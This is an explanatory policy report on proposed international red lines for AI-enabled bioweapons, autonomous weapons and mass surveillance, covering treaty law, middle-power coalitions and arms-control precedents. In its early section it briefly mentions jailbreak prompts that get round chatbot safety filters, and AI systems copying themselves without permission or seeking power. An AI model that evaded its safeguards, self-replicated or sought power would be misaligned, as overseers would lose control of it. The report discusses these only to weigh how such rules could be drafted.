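# Binding international red lines on AI-enabled bioweapons, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and what coalitions of middle powers could achieve

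## What a binding red line is, and which countries count as middle powers

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, a red line is a rule that forbids an act outright instead of weighing its costs and benefits. Campaigners, United Nations officials and a number of governments want international law to prohibit three uses of AI: making biological weapons, letting weapons select and attack people without further human action, and mass surveillance, which means tracking whole populations rather than just suspects. The United States, Russia and China oppose much of this or hesitate over it. It is unclear how much other states, particularly the middle powers, can achieve without them. "Middle powers" is a loose term for countries with significant economic, technical or diplomatic weight, excluding the United States and China (and, in arms talks, Russia).

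Most regulation weighs benefits against harms. A medicines agency does this when it assesses a drug, and it can revise its decision when new data arrive. A red line prohibits an act whatever its benefits. Under the law on torture, for example, no government may argue in its defence that the interrogation would have saved lives. A red line therefore avoids an argument about probabilities that AI researchers cannot settle. It must also be drafted carefully, because a badly placed line can be moved only if the parties agree.

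### Uses and behaviours

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of such bans, distinguishes use red lines from behavioural red lines. It appears on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. A use red line restricts what people and states may do with AI. The article's example is a ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, which applies even if the software is capable of it. A behavioural red line restricts what the AI system itself may do, and so in practice restricts the company that builds it. The article's example is a system that must refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, even when a user tries to trick it.

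The distinction determines who has to prove what, and when. If a police force breaks a ban on public surveillance, a court can deal with it afterwards. But a behavioural red line, according to the OECD.AI article, requires the developer to show with high confidence, before release, that the system will not cross it, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must demonstrate a very low chance of failure before switching it on. The article says developers of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, probably cannot do this, because nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output and people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round its safety filters. If so, a strict behavioural red line would keep current models off the market until somebody learned to build them differently, which few governments that favour the phrase "red line" have said they want.

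Either kind of rule needs a boundary that an inspector or a court can apply. The OECD.AI article suggests that drafters first mark out conduct that is plainly acceptable and conduct that is plainly not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. This looks manageable for an AI system that copies itself without permission, because that is an identifiable event. It looks much harder for a system that "seeks power", since gathering resources is part of doing almost any task well.

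Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance call mainly for red lines on use, while biological weapons call for both kinds. States banned biological weapons themselves in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, but an AI system might now give people the know-how they lacked to make them.

### How a treaty binds a state

Most of the rules on treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. A state joins a treaty in stages. Its government first signs the text, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the state does not yet have to do what the treaty requires. It formally accepts those duties when it ratifies the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The BWC opened for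 signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, once 22 governments had ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is called a state party and is legally bound by it.

A state can sometimes join a treaty but exempt itself from a clause by making a reservation. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty rules reservations out or the exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose. Reservations are a particular danger to red lines. Many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, while reserving the right to use them against anyone who used them first. Between those states, the prohibition became a promise not to use these weapons first. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows no reservations to its articles.

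Arms treaties also commonly let a party withdraw on a few months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and each party judges for itself whether they have. A state is therefore bound only until its government is willing to accept the political consequences of withdrawing.

A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it without that state's consent. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would therefore place no direct legal duty on the United States, Russia or China if they stayed out of it. Customary law is an exception. When nearly all states follow a practice and regard it as law, it can bind even states that never signed anything, though a state that has objected consistently from the start is usually exempt. Custom takes time to form, and it is hard to establish over the objections of the states that engage most in the conduct it would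 ban.

A declaration creates no legal duties, even for those who sign it. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans and not AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. A government that ignores either commitment breaks its word but does not break the law. Company pledges are weaker still, because the company usually judges its own compliance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 technology organisations signed voluntary commitments to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Such limits can hold under pressure. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department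 of War. But Anthropic set those restrictions itself, and a future board could remove them.

Whether states can produce a treaty depends a good deal on the voting rule. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no state objects, so every state holds a veto. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, works this way. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries left Geneva in November 2026 with two more years of talks instead of the binding rules they wanted. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, or by two thirds on important questions. A majority there can open negotiations over a great power's objection but cannot make that power join. Consensus therefore tends to produce a weak text or none, while voting tends to produce a stronger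 text that the most heavily armed states do not join.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign added a deadline to the demand for an international agreement. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN in New York on 22 September 2025. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, the non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. By mid-2026 the organisers counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. Senior staff of OpenAI,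 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that their chief executives did not.

The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and they want those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Taken literally, this calls for a working treaty in fifteen months. In their notes on next steps, the organisers suggest a far more modest outcome by the same date, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement from a group of willing states that launches talks on a treaty. Whether the deadline is met therefore depends on which standard is used.

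The campaign also does not fix a list of red lines. Its website gives examples, including all three harms discussed here, but leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. That made it easier to collect signatures from people who would disagree over any particular ban, but it left governments with no definite proposal to accept or refuse. The organisers say the same six fields came up at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. Mass surveillance is not among them, although every member state has already condemned it on paper in the UNESCO recommendation.

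In the launch release, the campaigners cite past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The BWC is a treaty, but the UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which the General Assembly adopted by a divided vote in 2005, is not binding. The campaign also reads American policy generously. Its organisers list the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as something to build on because it calls for better testing of AI systems. Transformer quoted a different passage, a complaint that too many international efforts had "advocated for burdensome regulations", and expected American opposition to keep the Call from changing much. That passage is a better guide to the American position because it is about international agreements.

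The largest joint step governments had taken by early December 2026 was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and more than 30 leaders had endorsed the text by the end of October. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and verify them. The call is not binding and does not forbid any use of AI. It does not mention AI-made biological weapons or the lethal use of autonomous systems, though Stubb named both among his worries, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν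 διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report that draws on his remarks to POLITICO. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

Three days later, the French center and The Future Society joined the group AI Safety Connect in publishing its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They welcomed the leaders' call and still asked governments to open negotiations, but their emphasis had shifted to limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

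Britain and France did sign the next text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government files under "diplomatic statement". On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies committed to a common framework for testing models, to sharing information about incidents and to protecting whistleblowers. They single out misuse for biological and other mass-casualty weapons as a risk to reduce. The passage closest to a red line is a promise by developers to build mechanisms that can shut their models down, which is a safeguard rather than a prohibition.

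Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, or near the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that states should urgently launch negotiations on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners had wanted talks to open by the end of 2026, which was the lesser of their two goals for that date. With five weeks left, Guterres was still asking for talks on autonomous weapons, the weapons that diplomats have discussed longest. Governments had made good progress towards common testing but very little towards common bans.

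### Middle powers

There is no official list of middle powers. Some scholars of international relations define them by rank, as the states below the great powers in wealth, population and armed forces. Others define them by conduct, as the states that mediate, build coalitions and work through institutions. Defining them by conduct is not much use here because it assumes that middle powers are good at building coalitions, which needs to be tested.

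Ranking countries is also difficult, because a country's rank in one field is a poor guide to its rank in another. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr count India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union as middle powers, in a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Yet India and France both have nuclear weapons, India has more people than China, and France has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The EU's smaller members have little weight alone, but the Netherlands, also a fairly small country, is home to the only firm that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

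The label "middle powers" can also suggest a common interest that does not exist. Renata Dwan, a UN Foundation fellow, worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she told Goldberg that developing countries in those negotiations asked whether "safety" was a way to keep them from the technology, and that some feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She sees more agreement on safety now. Still, the closing appeal at the leaders' summit in Barbados was for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Countries such as Kenya or Brazil will probably ask the same question of a coalition that offers them only prohibitions.

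The phrase "middle powers" owes much of its popularity in AI policy to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who used a January 2026 speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos to call on these countries to work together against greater powers. That June, policy experts discussed the idea at the British High Commission in Ottawa, under a rule that kept most speakers anonymous. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that many of those present thought middle powers could create a new authority over AI companies, independent of both Washington and Beijing. One advocate, back from California, said that some people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith.

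A policy adviser at the meeting was less hopeful. The adviser thought the Davos speech had seen little meaningful follow-up, and that if Carney announced tomorrow that Canada wanted to pause the development of AI, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to make anyone listen. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. But that week, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it.

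These remarks are unattributed and come from a single discussion, and the view from California is second-hand. The adviser's point is still hard to dispute, but it applies to a pause in building AI, which means stopping companies in other countries. Canada doesn't need chips to ban its own police from using facial recognition to track crowds, or its own army from fielding a weapon that selects its own targets. How much a middle power can do alone depends on who commits the harm, and the existing law also differs depending on who commits it.

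| Harm | Who commits it | Main treaty or law in place | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons | States, armed groups or individuals, possibly with help from a general-purpose AI system | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes, its states parties, but without inspections; it reaches companies only through national law |
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces, and armed groups that can buy or build them | The general laws of war; no treaty on autonomy itself, only talks under the CCW | The laws of war do; there is no specific rule to bind anyone |
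| Mass surveillance | Governments, mostly over people on their own territory | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021); the EU's AI Act, which bans social scoring and some live biometric identification | The recommendation does not; the AI Act does, within the EU |

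## Arms treaties made without the great powers

Supporters of binding bans on AI uses often point to arms treaties that other states completed while great powers objected or stayed away. The four main examples are the Ottawa treaty on landmines (1997), the Oslo treaty on cluster munitions (2008), the Arms Trade Treaty (2013) and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017). All four are in force. The United States and Russia belong to none of them, and China has joined only the Arms Trade Treaty. States can clearly make law this way, but it is harder to establish whether the treaties change what armies do, especially the armies of states that never joined. The answer differs from one treaty to the next.

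### How the method works

Arms treaties made without the great powers start with a failed negotiation. In May 1996 a CCW conference on landmines ended with rules on their use, such as a requirement that metal detectors be able to find them, but no ban. Ten years later CCW members could not even agree to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The CCW decides by consensus, so its agreements can go no further than the least willing military power allows. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) makes the same criticism of the consensus rule in talks on autonomous weapons.

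A small group of governments then moves the talks elsewhere. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a meeting in Ottawa by inviting every government to return in 14 months to sign a ban that had not yet been negotiated. Austria wrote the draft, and Norway hosted the final talks. Moving the talks also let the organisers set conditions for taking part. Governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a total ban to participate fully in the final talks, and the rest could only observe.

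Campaigners and the Red Cross supply evidence and pressure, and have usually been at work for years by this point. Six organisations that worked in mined countries founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation. The most useful evidence concerned the military case for the weapon. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, which found little sign that antipersonnel mines had decided any of them. During the cluster munitions talks, several governments wanted to exempt newer bomblets with self-destruct fuses, which supposedly worked about 99% of the time. Researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid examined one such model in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and estimated that about a tenth had failed to explode, and the exemption lost most of its support.

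The new forum also needs a rule that lets states adopt a text by vote. Two thirds of the states present could have adopted the landmine and cluster munitions treaties this way. Nobody called a vote on either, but because a vote was possible, a government that could not block the text had to bargain over it or leave. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before the main duties applied, found too little support, and stayed out of the landmine treaty. Britain, by contrast, gave way in the last days of the 2008 Dublin conference on cluster munitions, when its prime minister, Gordon Brown, agreed to give up all British stocks of the weapons.

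The last step is to set a ratification threshold that the willing states can reach alone. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to enter into force. After India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 in Geneva, the General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But that treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States, China and India, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

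### Four treaties

| Treaty | Leading sponsors | From launch to text | How states adopted it | Ratifications needed | Parties | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa (landmines) | Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium, South Africa | October 1996 to September 1997 | Without a vote | 40; in force March 1999 | 162 (November 2026) | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Oslo (cluster munitions) | Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru | February 2007 to May 2008 | Without a vote | 30; in force August 2010 | 112 (September 2026) | United States, Russia, China, India |
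| Arms Trade Treaty | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya, Britain | December 2006 to April 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | 50; in force December 2014 | 116 (2025) | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | December 2016 to July 2017 | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | 50; in force January 2021 | 74 (late 2025) | All nine nuclear-armed states |

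The Ottawa treaty is the model for the others. It forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they may not make reservations. The treaty was signed by 122 governments in the first two days. France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, both joined, so "without the great powers" here means without the United States, Russia and China.

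Norway and its partners reused the design for cluster munitions, with two concessions. American allies wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces, so Article 21 of the 2008 treaty allows joint operations with states that have not joined it. Article 2 exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets, provided that each bomblet is fairly heavy, can disable itself and can detect and attack a single target. This exemption covers some sensor-fused shells that pick out vehicles on their own. The drafters of a humanitarian ban thus treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians, an argument that defenders of autonomous weapons still use.

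The Arms Trade Treaty is a weaker example of bypassing the great powers than its voting record suggests. Only part of the treaty, which governs exports of conventional arms, is a red line. Article 6 prohibits a sale if the exporter knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain other grave crimes. For most other sales, Article 7 requires the exporter to weigh the risks. The United States cast the only vote against starting the process in 2006, and accepted it in 2009 on condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus. A conference in July 2012 ended without agreement after the United States asked for more time. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text, and within a week its sponsors took it to the General Assembly, where those three had almost no support.

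But negotiators had already shaped the text to suit Washington, and the United States voted for it. The vote overrode three isolated governments, while Russia, China and India abstained. The Obama administration signed the treaty, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would not join. China joined in 2020.

In the nuclear case, the majority went ahead over the objections of nuclear powers. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the human effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and in December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to open negotiations on a treaty banning them. Every nuclear-armed state stayed away from the talks. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the only vote against the treaty.

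### Whether the treaties changed states that stayed out

Adam Bower, a political scientist, makes the optimistic case in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which studies the landmine treaty and the statute of the International Criminal Court. He argues that a treaty most states accept as law changes expectations even for those that refuse it. Governments outside the treaty have to justify conduct they once did not have to justify, and some change their behavior. Campaigners call this stigma, and say a treaty also puts more practical pressure on weapons manufacturers because banks stop financing them and their export market disappears.

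The landmine figures support this argument fairly well up to about 2024. More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines. By 2025 only 12 were still producing them or keeping the option open, and just four seemed to be active, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Of the 31 states then outside the treaty, the campaign found that four had laid mines since mid-2024: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and the United States were not among them. The campaign is an advocacy group, but it also publishes findings that hurt its cause, including violations by treaty members.

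Votes at the UN are much weaker evidence. The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) counted 131 votes for a resolution supporting that treaty in December 2025, with 2 against and 41 abstentions, and noted that 20 states outside the treaty have voted for it every year since 2021. Such a vote doesn't commit a government to anything. All five states that have left the landmine treaty used to vote for the equivalent resolution.

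Financial pressure has worked on companies, at least for a time. Twelve parties to the cluster munitions treaty prohibit investment in manufacturers of the weapons. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016, citing weak orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too. But Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that Israel had resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Investors can make a small, unpopular product line not worth the trouble for a company, but they have little influence over a government that orders the weapons itself.

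Trade has followed the same pattern. For decades there was almost no open market in antipersonnel mines, and the United States had banned their export since October 1992. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, contrary to a policy it had adopted two years earlier. By then it had also sent Ukraine cluster munitions. North Korea has supplied cluster munitions to Russia. The four treaties, unlike the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, impose no trade penalties on countries that stay out, so an outsider that buys or sells the banned weapons risks little more than criticism.

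Stigma therefore seems to restrain non-parties mainly when they have no pressing use for the weapon. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* quotes the campaign's researchers, who called the scale of Russia's mine-laying in Ukraine the largest in decades. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reported that the Trump administration had reversed earlier American limits on mines, and that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The Iranian case is weak evidence of a return to banned mines, because the Ottawa treaty does not cover antivehicle mines and the case rests on images that outside researchers located.

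### What would have happened anyway

Some of the restraint predates the Ottawa treaty. The United States banned exports five years before the treaty, in the same month that the campaign was founded, so it cannot have been responding to a treaty that nobody had proposed. It may have been responding to the same public revulsion that later produced one.

States also choose whether to join, and those that expect to need mines stay out, so comparing members with non-members overstates what membership does. Casualty figures can also overstate the treaty's effect. Cambodia's prime minister has said that landmine casualties there fell from more than 4,300 in 1996 to fewer than 100 a year over the past decade, according to TRT World's *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines*. The treaty helped bring in money for clearance, but Cambodia's long civil war also ended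 in 1998, and casualties would have fallen a good deal without any treaty.

The global toll is rising. The campaign recorded 5,757 people killed or injured in 2023, 6,279 in 2024 and at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, account for about half of the 2025 figure. Much of the harm in Syria came from old explosives, as families went home after the Assad government fell. These totals include casualties from cluster bomblets, shells and the improvised mines of armed groups, as well as factory-made antipersonnel mines. Those factory-made mines alone caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020.

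The best evidence that the treaty changed anything is that its members destroyed their mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million. An army that had no plans to use its mines could simply have kept them in storage. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, and each destroyed about a million mines to comply. They probably would not have done so without a treaty. The cluster munitions treaty has a similar record. Its members have destroyed 179 million bomblets, and no member is confirmed to have used, made or transferred the weapon after joining.

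### The nuclear ban

No such evidence exists for the nuclear ban. None of its parties had nuclear weapons when it joined, so none had any to destroy. South Africa and Kazakhstan had given theirs up in the 1990s. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, and neither has any NATO member. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Victoria Yusupov, 2026), a round-up sympathetic to the ban, noted that nuclear-armed states were resisting disarmament commitments and spending more on their arsenals.

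On the day in 2017 that states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the United States, Britain and France said jointly that they did not intend ever to join it and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. The second statement put their objection on record from the start, in case the ban became customary law.

Supporters answer that the treaty is young and that stigma builds slowly. They also say the treaty gives parliaments and pension funds in allied countries a reason to distance themselves from nuclear weapons. They may yet be right, but the landmine treaty progressed much faster. Five years after it entered into force, it had more than 140 parties, and many of them had destroyed stockpiles. The nuclear ban reached its five-year mark in January 2026 with about half as many parties, and no warheads had been dismantled under it.

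### The withdrawals

Until 2025 no state had left the landmine treaty. That March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving together. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister followed in April, saying the country faced no immediate military threat but should be able to prepare for one. The Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026.

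Some of these countries' generals had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that far more efficient weapons could replace mines, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up too many soldiers in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability. The ministers may mainly have wanted to show Russia, and their own voters, that they would rule nothing out, though this does not fit Poland very well. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).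 Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028, roughly the number it destroyed.

The exit clause probably affected the timing of the withdrawals. A party may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban during a war, but the clause also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. It has since made, acquired and laid antipersonnel mines, some of them dropped by drone.

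Ukraine's lawyers rely on the Vienna Convention, which lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argue that Ukraine joined the landmine treaty counting on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States had given it in 1994. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that this rule does not apply during armed conflict. That is doubtful, because the article it cites says only that the convention does not prejudge the effects of war on treaties. The campaign has a better argument in the landmine treaty itself, which prohibits mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and blocks withdrawal in wartime. Given those terms, its drafters can hardly have meant to allow suspension. But no court is likely to hear the case, and Ukraine continues to use the mines.

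Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government cited Russia's war in Ukraine, where Russian forces have used the weapon heavily, and said Lithuania needed every available means of defence.

At least 22 parties to the landmine treaty expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the campaign called the public response "relatively muted". The departures are a small share of the membership, and the treaty has also gained a member. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that Lebanon joined in May 2026, during an armed conflict. The loss is proportionally larger in Europe. Every EU member and every NATO ally except the United States used to belong. Now 22 of 27 EU members and 26 of 32 NATO allies do, and the countries that left account for most of NATO's border with Russia. The campaign's list of actual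 and potential producers has grown from 12 countries to 15, and Poland is among those that already appear to be active.

### What made success likelier

Visible victims helped to start every one of these negotiations, but they cannot explain why the results differed. Campaigners usually credit the landmine ban to the visible suffering of victims. Survivors on crutches spoke to delegates, and photographs of injured children reached voters who had never heard of the CCW. But survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had described their injuries for seventy years before the nuclear ban, and that ban did not lead any nuclear-armed government to give up a warhead.

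Mines are also easy to count. A government can report how many it owns, destroy them in front of observers and declare that none remain. The definition is simple too, since the ban covers mines that a person sets off by stepping on them but not those that a soldier detonates by command. That makes it easier to accuse a government of cheating. But nuclear warheads are also countable, and the United States and Russia spent decades counting each other's.

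Military value explains more of the difference. Generals could replace mines with other weapons, and many privately thought them a nuisance to their own troops. Cluster munitions are harder to do without, since they let artillery hit a spread-out force quickly, and the treaty banning them has 50 fewer parties than the mine treaty and more producers outside it. Nuclear-armed states regard their weapons as the foundation of their security, and none has joined the nuclear ban. Four treaties are too few to prove the pattern, and the nuclear ban is also the youngest. Still, the withdrawals from the mine treaty support it. Finland's mines were as cruel in 2025 as in 2012, but its government had come to think it might need them.

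A banned weapon's military value can therefore rise after a state has signed. A coalition that wants an AI ban to last would do best to choose practices that armies and police forces can already manage without, and to get the treaty into force before a war or a rival changes their minds. Counting banned weapons will be harder than it was with mines, because two drones can look identical from outside even if only one has software that lets it choose its own target.

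## Autonomous weapons: the rules proposed and the vetoes in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets on its own once activated, so whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Such a system need not contain AI, and an antipersonnel mine is a crude example. A drone whose pilot watches a screen and decides when to fire does not qualify.

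This definition leaves out much of what alarms people about AI in war. Mother Jones reported that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. If an officer approved each strike, however hastily, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that the magazine cited. Only some of those drones were even partly autonomous, so a ban on autonomous weapons would probably have spared few of the victims.

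### A ban on two kinds of weapon, and limits on the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a two-part rule, and many governments favour something like it. The first part bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that are designed or used to attack people directly. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes the unpredictable ones as weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee or control. The second part restricts all other autonomous weapons. Under conditions the Red Cross set out in 2021, they should attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and number of strikes, away from civilians, and under a human supervisor who can switch them off in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, asks for nearly the same.

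The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the existing laws of war. An attacker must tell civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. An attacker cannot do this with a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable. The ban on targeting people rests more on ethics. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that no machine should be allowed to decide who lives and who dies, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Better engineering might one day make autonomous weapons predictable, but that would not answer Türk's objection.

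A missile-defence interceptor passes the test easily. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so navies have for decades used systems that, in automatic mode, fire at anything that approaches like a missile. The target is plainly a military object, and the weapon operates for a short time near the ship. The condition about supervision still matters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile, and its operators had little time to question the classification.

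Whether a munition that hunts vehicles meets the conditions depends on how its user sets it. An artillery shell that scans a small patch of ground for a few seconds and then strikes a tank easily meets them. A drone that circles a valley for hours, looking for anything shaped like a truck, probably does not, because farmers also drive trucks and the commander cannot know who will be on the road hours after launch. If the drone's software kept learning in flight and changed what it treated as a target, the drone would become unpredictable and the ban would cover it. The rule allows a weapon to target a tank even though the people inside may die, but it does not allow a weapon to target people themselves.

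The rule would ban any drone that selects people as targets, however accurate. Carrying a rifle does not show whether a man is a soldier, a policeman or a shepherd, and the law protects even a soldier once he is wounded or trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, told the American broadcaster NPR that such systems cannot understand context as people do, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

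Some drones already in use come close to this line. Many of those flying in Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack, Mother Jones reported. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot chose the target and the software only keeps tracking it after jamming cuts the radio link. If the software can pick another person after losing the first, the drone is an autonomous weapon and the rule would ban it, and a software update could add that ability.

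Reports also conflict on whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon to kill. International Business Times UK reported that experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence of it. But the French agency AFP wrote in *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, published by The Times of Israel, that Russia had reportedly used fully autonomous drones "to deadly effect" in Ukraine. Outsiders rarely learn what part a human played in a particular attack, so both accounts may rest on the same few incidents.

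### The September text

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. The last of its five-yearly Review Conferences, which set the convention's programme, ended in December 2021 with an agreement to continue talks in a group of governmental experts, which any party may attend. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* blamed the failure to ban the weapons on resistance from Russia, the United States and others. A campaigner called the forum a dead end at the time and suggested that willing states go ahead without the rest, as they had with landmines.

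On 5 September 2026 that group agreed on a text by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country oversaw the talks, announced that 128 countries had accepted it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text defines the weapons and lists elements that a future agreement might contain, but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding.

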